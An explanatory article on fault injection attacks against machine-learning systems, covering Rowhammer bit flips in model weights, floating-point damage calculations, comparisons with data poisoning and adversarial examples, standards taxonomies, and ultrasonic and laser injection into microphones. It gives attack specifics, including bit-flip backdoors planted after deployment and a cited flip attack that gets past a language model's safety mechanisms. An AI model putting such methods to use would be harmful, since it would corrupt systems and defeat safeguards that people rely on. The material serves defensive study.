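# Fault injection attacks on machine-learning systems

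## What fault injection is and where it enters a machine-learning system

Fault injection means deliberately making part of a computing system go wrong while it runs. Engineers do it to test whether a system can cope, and attackers do it to make a system misbehave to their advantage. The part may be a sensor, a memory chip, a processor or data moving between them. Methods range from a beam of light to a program that does little more than read memory very fast.

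Machine-learning systems give an attacker more to target than most software does. A model such as an image classifier computes its output from millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training. For each input, the model calculates intermediate results, called activations, and then an output such as a label, a steering command or the next word of a sentence. Changing the incoming signal, a weight or an activation may change the output, even if nobody has touched the training data or found a bug in the program.

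### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. A joint committee began work on common definitions in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, refined them in 2004. A failure is a departure from correct service that people or other systems can observe from outside. An error is a wrong value or state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, whether physical, like a particle striking a chip, or logical, like a mistake in a program.

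A car's LiDAR sensor measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has made a round trip of 60 metres, and the sensor reports a surface 30 metres away. If someone at the roadside sends laser pulses into the receiver, timed to arrive when such echoes would, those pulses are the fault. The error is the resulting false distance readings and the obstacle that the detection software then derives from them. The failure occurs when the car brakes for that obstacle on an empty road.

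Whether the false LiDAR reading is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. It is an internal error for the car as a whole, a failure for the LiDAR, and an external fault for the software that receives it. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain, in which the failure of one part becomes a fault for the next.

An error does not always cause a failure. Redundancy in the system may absorb it, or the wrong value may be overwritten or never used. In the example, a radar reading that shows a clear road may outweigh the LiDAR, the tracking software may discard an object that appears in only one scan, or the car may already be stopped at a red light. An external fault also causes an error only if the system has a weakness, in this case a receiver that cannot distinguish its own echo from a pulse from another source. In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious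 external fault. The 2004 paper gives the example of someone heating a memory chip with a hairdryer until its errors create a security vulnerability in the software.

A fault model is a set of assumptions about which faults can occur in a system, including where and when they occur, how many there are and what form they take. Anyone who tests or attacks a system needs one. For example, one fault model assumes that a single random bit changes somewhere in the weights, while another assumes that an attacker can change any twenty bits they choose. A system that tolerates the first may still fail under the second.

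### From testing to attack

Fault injection began as a way to test how computers respond to faults that occur naturally. In the 1970s engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched what the computer did. Later they exposed boards to radiation, and then they imitated hardware faults in software, which was cheaper. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", traces the literature to a 1975 report that cosmic rays had caused four upsets in satellite circuits over 17 years of operation.

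Fault injection, first used as a test, became an attack in cryptography. A 1997 theoretical paper showed that hardware faults could break encryption systems. Smartcards were an obvious target because they often have to keep secrets from the person holding them. The attacker runs the same calculation with and without a fault, and the difference between the results reveals information about the key. Laser attacks on chips followed in 2002, and Rowhammer in 2014. In Rowhammer, rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, and an attacker can cause this with software alone.

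Neural networks became targets soon afterwards. Rakin (2019) pointed out in *Bit Flip Attack Crushing Neural Network With Progressive Bit Search* that a network's weights are normally stored in main memory, where Rowhammer can alter them. But the methods used against ciphers had to be adapted. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that one wrong bit in a cipher's key disturbs every operation that uses the key, whereas a network usually tolerates a little random noise in its weights. The attacker therefore has to work out which faults would do the most damage. Ciphers are also public standards, while networks differ in structure and in how they store numbers, so an attacker may not know these details of the target.

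### The deployed pipeline

A deployed model is one stage in a process that starts at a sensor and ends in a decision or an action, and faults can enter at any stage.

The chain starts with a transducer, which turns light, sound or motion into a voltage. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, observe that no one can authenticate this conversion. A beam of light cannot carry a cryptographic signature the way a message can. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of knowledge about sensors, distinguish signals of the right kind but outside the intended range from signals of the wrong kind. Ultrasound that registers in a microphone meant for audible speech is out of range. Sound that shakes the moving parts of a motion sensor at their resonant frequency is of the wrong kind, since the sensor is meant to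 measure movement. The roadside laser fits neither group, because it sends the kind of light that the receiver is meant to detect.

The raw voltage is weak and noisy, so the next stage, signal conditioning, amplifies it and filters out unwanted frequencies. The wires act as antennas for radio energy, most strongly when their length is close to a quarter of the wavelength. An amplifier that is not perfectly linear can turn a fast oscillation into a steady offset, which later stages cannot distinguish from a measurement.

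Digitisation adds another weakness. An analogue-to-digital converter takes samples at fixed intervals, and a signal that oscillates too fast for the sampling rate shows up as a slow one. At 1,000 samples a second, a tone of 1,010 cycles per second yields the same samples as a tone of 10, because each sample falls only slightly later in the cycle than the last. Engineers place filters in front of converters to prevent this, but the filters don't block all of the fast signal. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) examined how readily commercial converters turn fast interference into slow, meaningful-looking signals.

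Preprocessing software crops and rescales an image, or groups LiDAR points into blocks, and stores the resulting numbers in memory. A fault in that memory, or on the cable that leads to it, corrupts the model's input without affecting the model's computation.

Weights and activations make up most of the model state, the values a running model depends on. According to *BARE-AI* (2026), weights may be stored in separate memory chips or in smaller memories on the processor. A bus connects the separate chips to the processor, and an attacker who can attach a probe to it can alter data in transit. AI hardware increasingly uses memory stacked inside the processor's package, which removes this exposed connection. Activations pass through the same memories, and an attacker can also make the chip compute them incorrectly by briefly disturbing its power or clock, a technique known as glitching.

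An activation exists for a fraction of a second, so a fault there often spoils a single answer. A corrupted weight affects every later input until someone reloads the model, because a chip that only runs a model does not normally rewrite its weights. Lee and colleagues note that training can often repair corrupted weights because it keeps updating them.

An attacker can also inject faults into program code. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes earlier attacks that changed instructions in a shared numerical library, or in the machine code that a compiler had produced from a model, without changing the weights. An attack on the library works across different models that use it.

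The last stage is the controller, which turns the model's output into an action such as braking or steering. A fault here can change the action even when the model's output is correct. Many of the safeguards are also near this end of the chain, including plausibility checks and sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that fusion, feedback control and intelligent perception all help against some sensor attacks, but that none is a complete defence.

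### What one flipped bit does

In the digital part of the pipeline, the basic fault is the bit flip, in which a stored or computed 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The harm it does depends first on how the machine represents numbers.

Most weights start out in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of 0.3504, which becomes 1.40 × 2^-2. The format has one bit for the sign, several for the exponent and the rest for the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1:

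value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − b) × 1.m

Here s is the sign bit, e the stored exponent and m the mantissa. The constant b is an offset that lets e, which is never negative, represent negative powers. The 32-bit format (FP32), which *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) writes out bit by bit, has 8 exponent bits, 23 mantissa bits and an offset of 127. The 16-bit format (FP16) has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and an offset of 15.

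A weight of 0.01 is 1.28 × 2^-7. In FP16 its stored exponent is −7 + 15 = 8, or 01000 in binary. Flip the leading bit and the exponent becomes 11000, which is 24, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2^9, about 655. In FP32 the stored exponent is 120, or 01111000. The same flip makes it 248, and the weight is now 1.28 × 2^121, about 3.4 × 10^36. Other bits of the same weight give very different results:

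| Bit that flips in 0.01 | Result in FP16 | Result in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 655 | about 3.4 × 10^36 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.000017 | about 5.4 × 10^-22 |
| Highest mantissa bit | about 0.014 | about 0.014 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | shifts by about 0.000008 | shifts by about 0.000000001 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit p multiplies or divides a value by 2^(2^p), where bits are numbered from zero, starting at the least significant. The top exponent bit is number 4 in FP16 and number 7 in FP32, which gives factors of 65,536 and about 3.4 × 10^38. A flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the value, while a flip from 1 to 0 divides it, producing an error that never exceeds the original value. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and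 most trained weights are much smaller than 2, so they are exposed to the more damaging 0-to-1 flip.

The rule has an exception at the upper end of the scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the FP32 value 1.5 produces NaN ("not a number"), not about 3.1 × 10^38 as *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states. The stored exponent of 1.5 is 127, or 01111111 in binary, so the flip produces 11111111, or 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. The result is NaN because the mantissa of 1.5 is not zero; for exactly 1.0, it would be infinity. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the damage spreads, but a program can detect it with one simple check. That check would miss a weight of 3.4 × 10^36, which is a legal number.

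Many deployed models use 8-bit integers instead and multiply them by a scale factor to recover the real values, a compression known as quantisation. In the usual encoding, the top bit counts as −128. Ten is 00001010, and flipping its top bit gives 10001010, or −128 + 10 = −118. If each step stands for 0.001, the weight goes from 0.010 to −0.118. This error is large, but no single flip can move such a weight by more than 128 steps. Quantised models keep a few numbers in wider formats, such as the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums. The attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) relies on these wider-format numbers.

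How much a bit flip changes a number does not determine how much it harms the model. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that flips outside the exponent mostly did little harm, and that the dangerous flips were from 0 to 1. But *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found that in image models, flipping the sign bit usually did more damage than flipping the top exponent bit, even though it changes the number far less. In language models, flipping the exponent bit could do more damage.

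### What attackers have and what they want

An attacker must be near a sensor to attack it. Most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed assume that the attacker never touches the victim's device. They assume the attacker has studied an identical device beforehand and can tell whether the attack worked by watching an indicator light or what the machine does next.

Attacks on memory often assume that the attacker and victim share a machine. Cloud providers run many customers' programs on the same hardware, and a program without special privileges may be able to use Rowhammer to corrupt another customer's data. Lee and colleagues describe a similar situation on shared reprogrammable chips, where one user's circuit can disturb the voltage supplied to another's. An attacker who physically possesses the device, as its owner or a thief does, has the most options and can open it, probe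 its bus and aim pulses or lasers at the chip. Assuming such access is reasonable for a camera or a phone but hard to justify for a server in a guarded building.

Apart from access to the machine, attacks differ in how much knowledge of the model they require. An attacker who has the weights can calculate in advance which bits would do the most damage if changed. Lin and colleagues think this is realistic because many developers publish their weights, but that reasoning doesn't apply to private models. According to Abumandour and colleagues, most earlier attacks on weights required the exact values and a batch of test data, and became outdated once the owner trained the model further. Their attack needs only the model's structure, meaning the size and format of each of its arrays of numbers.

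The crudest aim is to reduce the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. An attacker can also make the model get particular inputs wrong while it handles the rest correctly, so the owner may notice nothing. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. *TFL* (2026) notes that attacks on language models had mostly caused general degradation, without control over specific outputs, but it also cites one that needed fewer than 25 bit flips to get past a model's safety mechanisms.

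An attacker can deny service by flooding a sensor with noise or by running up a customer's bill. Lin and colleagues studied models that route each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, and chose bit flips that steer the text away from the sub-networks involved in ending an answer. The model keeps writing, and the customer pays roughly by the word. An attacker may also be able to steal a model's weights by comparing its outputs with and without a fault, much as with the smartcards.

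### Kinds of evidence

In laboratory experiments, investigators aim a signal at a sensor and record its output to find out whether a physical effect exists and what it takes to produce it. These experiments cannot show what a whole car would do, so vehicle tests check whether the false reading persists despite the other sensors and the tracking software and causes the car to take a false action.

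In simulations, researchers change bits in a copy of a model and measure its accuracy to learn which bits would matter if an attacker could flip them. Hardware demonstrations test whether an attacker can flip those bits on a real machine. Abumandour and colleagues tested one attack both ways, on ten models. When they could flip any bit they chose, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. On simulated memory where only one bit in a hundred million could flip, the highest share of runs was 84%. On a real server, median accuracy ended within 2.2 percentage points of guessing for every model.

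Faults in real hardware do not always match the simulation. Flipping the top exponent bit can change an FP32 weight by a factor of 10^38, which makes FP32 look like the more fragile format. But when *GPUHammer* (2025) caused real flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, some landed on the top exponent bit of FP16 weights and none on that of FP32 weights.

Field records show how often faults occur when nobody is attacking. Ko and colleagues use memory-error records from 100,000 servers at ByteDance and 15,000 AI accelerators at Huawei. Such records are a poor way to tell attacks from accidents, because a bit flip caused by an attacker looks the same in a log as one caused by a cosmic ray.

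Engineers also use fault injection for its original purpose, which is testing. In a fault-injection campaign, they inject a planned series of faults into their own system and record the outcome of each, to learn how the system fails and what share of the faults its safeguards catch. The results apply only to the fault model they chose, so engineers who inject only single random bit flips learn very little about what an attacker could do by choosing twenty bits to flip.

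## How fault injection differs from data poisoning and adversarial examples

Suppose someone wants a car's camera system to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. They could slip mislabelled photographs into the developer's training data, which is data poisoning. They could supply the developer with a model whose weights already cause this mistake, which is model poisoning. They could put tape on a stop sign so that a correctly working model misreads it, which makes the image of the taped sign an adversarial example. Or they could inject a fault by flipping bits in the weights while the car's computer runs, or by interfering with the camera. A cosmic ray might also flip the same bits by accident.

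A little notation shows where each attack acts. Training is a procedure A that turns data D into weights θ. The running model is a function f that turns an input x and those weights into an output y:

θ = A(D)

y = f(x, θ)

Data poisoning changes the training data D, and the training algorithm A then works as designed but learns the wrong thing. Model poisoning changes A or the parameters θ it produces. An adversarial example changes the input x, and the model f still works as designed. Fault injection makes a component malfunction. The sensor delivers an x that does not match the scene, the memory returns a θ different from the one the owner stored, or the processor computes something other than f.

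Avižienis and colleagues classify every attack as a malicious external fault, including adversarial examples such as tape on a sign, so the word "fault" alone does not distinguish fault injection from the other attacks. Fault injection has two rows in the table because a disturbed reading and a corrupted weight behave very differently afterwards.

| | What changes | When | Access needed | How long it lasts | Where traces remain | Repair |
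|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples or their labels | Before or during training | A way to add or alter training data | Until the owner retrains or repairs the model | Training set, weights file | Remove the bad examples and retrain; sometimes prune or fine-tune |
| Model poisoning | Parameters or training code | During training or supply | A part in the training, or control of a supplier | Until the owner replaces or repairs the model | Weights file, records of updates | Go back to a clean version, or retrain |
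| Adversarial example | One input, or an object in the scene | In use | Control of the input | While the input is present | The recorded input, if anyone kept it | Remove the input; retrain to make the model harder to fool |
| Fault injection: sensor or activation | A reading or an intermediate result | Usually in use | Closeness to the sensor, or a way to disturb the chip | Often a single answer, or as long as the signal | Sensor logs, or nowhere | Stop the disturbance and measure or compute again |
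| Fault injection: stored weights | The copy of the weights in memory | In use | A program on the same machine, or physical access | Until someone reloads the model | Memory only | Reload clean weights and block the route |
| Accidental fault | Any reading, stored value or result | At any time | None | From one answer to the life of a defective part | Hardware error logs, or nowhere | Reload or recompute; replace a defective part |

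The access column covers a wide range. *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers by how much of the machine they can reach. The weakest can only send queries remotely. Next are those with administrator-level control of the software, then those who can use or observe the hardware through its own commands, and finally those with physical access to it. Attackers can also reduce the access they need by combining steps. In one chain outlined in the paper, a crafted prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated memory access, and Rowhammer then alters the weights.

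Data poisoning may require no access to the victim's machines. Someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST.

### Why the repair differs

When a server starts a model, it copies the weights from a file on disk into memory. A bit flip in memory does not change the file, so reloading the file overwrites the error. But the owner may not know that a reload is needed. *FATCAT* (2026) points out that Ollama and vLLM, two programs for running language models, do not check the weights once they are in memory.

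Reloading a poisoned model restores the same poisoned weights, and there may never have been a clean version to go back to. The owner has to find and remove the bad examples and train again, or try a repair that takes less work. Vassilev and colleagues list pruning, which removes parts of the network, and fine-tuning, which trains the existing model a little further on clean data. Neither is certain to work, and researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning of a network's last few layers. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, most backdoors fade without repair if the malicious participants stop taking part regularly.

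Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker changes only the labels of training examples. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the victim may notice abnormal errors in testing, but by then has already paid for the computing used in training. A fault injected after deployment, by contrast, may affect a model that has already passed every test.

A checksum can detect bit flips in a model's weights but not data poisoning. It is a short number computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. If the owner computes a checksum from the trained weights and later compares it with one computed from the copy in memory, a bit flip shows up as a mismatch. Poisoned weights still match, because they were already bad when the owner computed the first checksum. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*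 (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, recommends that platforms support checking a model's integrity before it runs, but a single check at loading time would miss a bit that flips later.

An engineer with a misbehaving model can start by comparing the weights in memory with a trusted file. If they differ, something changed the weights after loading. If they match, the possible causes still include poisoning, adversarial inputs, sensor faults, altered program code and momentary faults in the calculation.

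Reloading the model removes the error but not the hardware weakness that allowed it, so an attacker who still shares the machine can flip the bit again. ETSI's *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022) notes that hardware may not be as easy to patch as software, that hardware mitigations are often partial, and that vulnerable equipment may be hard to reach.

### How NIST and ETSI classify the attacks

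Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by what the attacker can do. Data poisoning and model poisoning both happen at the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker has "training data control", the ability to insert or modify some of the training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker has "model control", which is control of the model's parameters. In their taxonomy, the attacker can get this control by inserting a hidden trigger into the model or by sending malicious updates in federated learning. Model poisoning also occurs in supply chains, where a supplier adds malicious code to a model. Adversarial examples belong to the deployment stage and require "testing data control", the ability to change the trained model's inputs.

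The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. Three of these are control of source code, the ability to send queries, and a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of training samples. None of the six is the ability to disturb a chip or a sensor. The taxonomy includes Rowhammer as a way to steal a model, not to damage one.

Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and they leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their taxonomy also excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, which rules out accidental faults. Banerjee and colleagues similarly separate "algorithmic" attacks, such as data poisoning, from "system" attacks, such as bit flips.

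Some fault injection attacks fall partly within NIST's scope. Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness of memory and would work just as well on data unrelated to machine learning. But an attacker who uses the model's mathematics to pick the twenty most damaging bits also exploits the model's statistical nature. NIST's scope therefore covers how the attacker chooses the bits but not how the attacker changes them.

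ETSI's 2022 report warns that attackers can inject faults through the circuits that neural-network chips use to save energy by lowering their voltage and clock speed. It also warns that heavy use of on-chip memory can cause reliability problems, and that performance loss from premature ageing can become a security vulnerability if attackers deliberately exploit this accidental wear. The report also says that attackers can use compromised hardware to corrupt the data that AI systems store and process, which makes hardware a possible route to data poisoning.

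Although the two documents start from different points, ETSI calls protecting a model's parameters a traditional data protection requirement, which is close to NIST's reason for leaving out platform attacks. But the traditional catalogues cover hardware thinly. ETSI cites the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software and hardware flaws maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. In March 2021, 95 of its 918 entries concerned hardware design, and ETSI described the list as strongly biased towards software. The list's hardware categories include one for memory and storage and another for power, clock and reset, where Rowhammer and glitching clearly fit. But a catalogue of chip weaknesses doesn't show a model's owner which weights matter most. A security team that follows NIST's taxonomy for the model and a traditional one for the server could easily overlook bit flips in weights, because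 each covers only part of the problem.

### Is flipping a deployed model's weights model poisoning?

Suppose an attacker uses Rowhammer to change a few weights in a model that has been in service for a month. Vassilev and colleagues' definitions don't settle whether this counts as poisoning. Their glossary limits poisoning to interference during the training stage, but their section on model poisoning describes attempts to "directly modify the trained ML model to inject malicious functionality into it", and their definition of model control doesn't restrict when the attacker has that control.

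Some sources do call such an attack poisoning. *Runtime conventional security threats*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, has a category named "direct runtime model poisoning", which it describes as "altering the parameters within the live system itself". OWASP's *Development-time threats* also uses "poisoning" broadly, for attacks on data, code, configuration or parameters that manipulate a model's behaviour. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the term from training data to model weights. The argument for this usage is that two copies of a model with the same bad weights give the same bad answers, whether the weights came from a malicious supplier or a disturbed memory chip.

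*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) is a survey of attacks that slow models down. It similarly groups weight tampering, including bit flips, with data poisoning and backdoors, because in all of them the harm is in the model and inspecting inputs reveals nothing unusual. According to the survey, some limits work regardless of how the model was harmed. For example, if a bit flip stops a language model from ending its answers, a cap on output length still cuts them off.

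The EU's AI Act uses narrower terms. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces part of the Act, ties data poisoning to the training data set and model poisoning to "pre-trained components used in training". A bit flip in a finished model fits neither description, but it still falls under the same paragraph's general requirement that high-risk systems resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. OWASP does use the term "runtime model poisoning", but it classifies such attacks as conventional security threats and recommends conventional protections: access control, checksums, encryption and isolated execution environments.

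OWASP's category is also wider than fault injection. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password could overwrite the weights with an ordinary command. This is runtime model poisoning in OWASP's sense, but it involves no hardware fault. Conversely, a fault in an activation or in program code can produce the same wrong answer without changing any weights, so "model poisoning" describes it poorly.

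The narrower usage is more helpful to someone who has to find and repair the damage. "Poisoned" suggests searching the training data and its suppliers for a bad file, whereas a flipped weight requires reloading the model and inspecting the machine. The distinction disappears if somebody saves the corrupted weights back to disk or continues training from them, because the fault is then part of the model and reloading no longer removes it.

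### Borderline cases

A stop sign painted so that a car's model classifies it as a speed limit sign is an adversarial example. No fault is injected, because the camera records the paint accurately, the memory holds the right weights and the processor computes correctly. Xiao and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey of sensor weaknesses because these attacks do not exploit a vulnerability in the sensor.

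An attacker can make an adversarial example, such as a painted stop sign, without an algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. If someone replaces the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign, the new sign is not an adversarial example, because the model classifies it correctly.

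An attack can be both fault injection and an adversarial example. For instance, an attacker can calculate an arrangement of false LiDAR points that a detector will take for a car, then send laser pulses that make the sensor report those points. This is fault injection by sensor spoofing because the pulses make the sensor misreport the scene. It also fits NIST's definition of an adversarial example because the attacker chose the points to mislead the detector.

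The defence depends on whether a laser attack on a lidar is treated as fault injection or as an adversarial example. A fault-injection defence is a receiver that can reject foreign pulses, which stops the attack whatever the pattern. Training the detector on such patterns, as one would against adversarial examples, may make them less effective, but the attacker can still inject points that look just like a real car. If the laser instead projects a shape onto a road sign and a camera records the lit sign faithfully, the attack is an adversarial example, as it would be if the shape were painted on the sign.

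**Spoofed readings that end up in training data.** The false readings are a sensor fault on the day of the attack, but they become poisoned data if the system logs them and the owner later trains on the log. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk for detectors that watch industrial plants for attacks. Operators often retrain such a detector on recent data because a plant's normal readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack.

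Switching off the source of the false signal ends the sensor fault but does not repair the retrained model. The owner has to find the affected part of the log, delete it and train again. An attacker who only wanted to make one car brake could have the same effect on the model as one who meant to poison it, although NIST's definition of poisoning assumes an adversary who interferes with training.

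*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) notes that attackers can use faults to plant backdoors either during training or after deployment. NIST's account of backdoor poisoning assumes an attacker who controls both training data, to teach the model the trigger, and test data, to show it the trigger later. An attacker who plants the backdoor by flipping bits after deployment still needs control of test data, but not of training data. Searching the training set or scanning the weights file would find nothing, because this backdoor exists only in memory. "Backdoor" describes the model's behaviour, while "fault injection" describes how the attacker produced it. Reloading the weights file removes this backdoor, but one learned from poisoned data would return because it is saved in the file.

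A faulty chip can corrupt a model's weights during training. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as the weight changes. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the weight. With a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight should fall by 0.005. If the chip flips the gradient's sign bit, the weight rises by 0.005 instead, and later steps may well correct it. If the chip flips the top exponent bit of the gradient in FP32, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10^38 and the weight falls by about 1.7 × 10^36, which ruins it at once.

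Errors from a defective chip during training are an accidental fault rather than poisoning, because nobody has attacked the model. The damage still resembles poisoning because it goes into the weights that the developer saves. The developer can repair it by replacing the chip and resuming from a version saved before the errors began. ETSI's 2026 specification requires platforms that train models to offer this kind of recovery for both accidental errors and cyberattacks. Recovery depends on noticing the problem, but silent data corruption triggers no alarm and leaves no obvious point to return to.

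If an attacker causes the same errors by disturbing the chip's voltage, NIST's two tests conflict. The attack interferes with the training process, which matches the glossary's description of model poisoning, but it also targets the platform, which puts it outside the taxonomy's scope. Mathematically, the attack resembles a known form of model poisoning, in which a malicious participant in federated learning sends a bad update to the server. Servers can try to filter out suspicious updates, and this might also catch a broken chip's more extreme errors. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can shape updates to get past these filters, which a broken chip could do only by chance.

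## Laboratory experiments on sensors

The microphone in a smart speaker contains a thin membrane facing a fixed plate, and the two hold an electric charge. Sound bends the membrane, which changes the gap between them. A small chip turns that change into a voltage, which other circuits turn into numbers. These circuits don't check whether audible sound bent the membrane. Ultrasound also bends it, and a flickering laser beam can have the same effect.

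In Xiao and colleagues' terms, the ultrasound is an out-of-range signal and the laser light is a cross-field signal, meaning one of a different physical kind from what the sensor measures. Definitions of "out of range" differ. Xiao and colleagues include a laser that blinds a camera, because it is too strong. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) treats a bright LED that blinds a light sensor as "in-band", because light is what the sensor measures. Manufacturers mostly test a sensor's accuracy with the signals it should receive, so datasheets rarely include its response to other signals.

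An attacker can use either kind of signal for jamming or for spoofing. Jamming makes the reading useless by burying the true value in noise or driving the sensor to its limit. Spoofing produces a false reading that looks genuine, and usually takes more skill. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 studies of attacks with electromagnetic signals. According to the review, an attacker needs little precision to disrupt a device, but to control it must match the timing of its sampling and the signal strength it expects.

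### How an unwanted signal becomes a reading

*PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into two steps. The signal first has to enter the sensor's circuit, and the circuit then has to turn it into a misleading measurement.

Resonance is one way in. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs, and like a child's swing it moves furthest when something pushes it at its natural frequency. If r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency, the mass moves further than it would under a steady push of the same force by a factor of

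1 / √((1 − r²)² + (r/Q)²)

Q is higher when the springs damp the motion less. With Q = 100, sound at the natural frequency moves the mass 100 times as far as a steady push of the same force would. At twice that frequency, it moves the mass only a third as far as the steady push. An attacker therefore has to find the right frequency, but can then use much weaker sound.

Radio energy enters a sensor through its wires. A 5-centimetre wire picks up signals near 1.5 gigahertz especially well because its length is a quarter of their 20-centimetre wavelength.

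The injected signal usually oscillates much faster than the signals the software is designed to detect, and most of it would average out to zero. But saturation, nonlinearity and aliasing can each convert it to a lower frequency.

Saturation occurs when a signal exceeds the range that a component can handle. Suppose an amplifier can output between 0 and 3.3 volts and rests at 1 volt. An interfering wave that swings 2 volts either way would move the output between −1 and 3 volts, but the output cannot go below 0. The bottom of each wave is cut off, so the average output rises from 1 volt to about 1.22. Later stages that smooth out the oscillation leave a steady shift, as if the measured quantity had changed.

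Nonlinearity is a slight distortion that every real amplifier adds. To a good approximation, the output for an input s is

output = A·s + B·s²

where B is small. An attacker takes a voice signal m and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier:

s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

This contains no audible frequencies. Squaring it gives

s² = ½ · (1 + m)² · (1 + cos(4πft))

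The filter after the amplifier removes everything near f and 2f. What remains of the squared term is

B/2 + B·m + B·m²/2

The first part is a constant, the second is the original voice and the third is distortion. The voice is now in the frequency range the microphone is designed to record, so the filter cannot remove it.

Aliasing happens at the converter, where a tone too high for the sampling rate appears as a lower one. A tone of frequency f sampled at a rate F appears at |f − kF|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/F. At 1,000 samples a second, a tone of 2,003 hertz (cycles per second) appears at 3 hertz. A tone of exactly 2,000 hertz would give the same value at every sample, which looks like a constant offset.

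### Microphones

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) exploited the nonlinearity of microphones to give voice commands that people nearby could not hear. The researchers drove an ultrasonic speaker with a laboratory signal generator and measured 125 decibels at 10 centimetres from the speaker. They tested 16 kinds of device, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, which used seven speech-recognition systems in total. They counted an attempt as a success only if the system transcribed every word correctly.

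Nearly all the devices accepted commands, but the maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. An iPhone 4s recognised commands at 175 centimetres and an iPhone 6s at only 4, although both used Apple's Siri. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the microphones, amplifiers and filters. They also built a portable version from a phone and additional parts costing less than three dollars. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) tested the same idea and reported success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

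Turning up the volume can reveal the attack, because the speaker is also nonlinear and makes the hidden voice audible at high power. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier workaround that split the signal among 61 speakers and reached 7.6 metres. Xiao and colleagues put the longest range in the literature at around 20 metres.

Designers can make a microphone's membrane less sensitive to ultrasound or its amplifier more linear, but Xiao and colleagues consider some nonlinearity unavoidable. Software can also detect ultrasound-injected commands in the recorded audio, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a trained classifier.

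Light reaches much further than ultrasound. Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser in step with one of four recorded commands and aimed it at the microphone openings of 17 products. They first measured the laser power each device needed at 30 centimetres, using motorised mirrors to position the spot. They then mounted the laser behind a telephoto lens on a tripod and aimed it by hand along a corridor. A test succeeded only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row.

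| Device | Minimum power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | at least 110 m | at least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, second generation | 2.9 mW | 50 m | at least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | none | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | none | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | none | 5 m |

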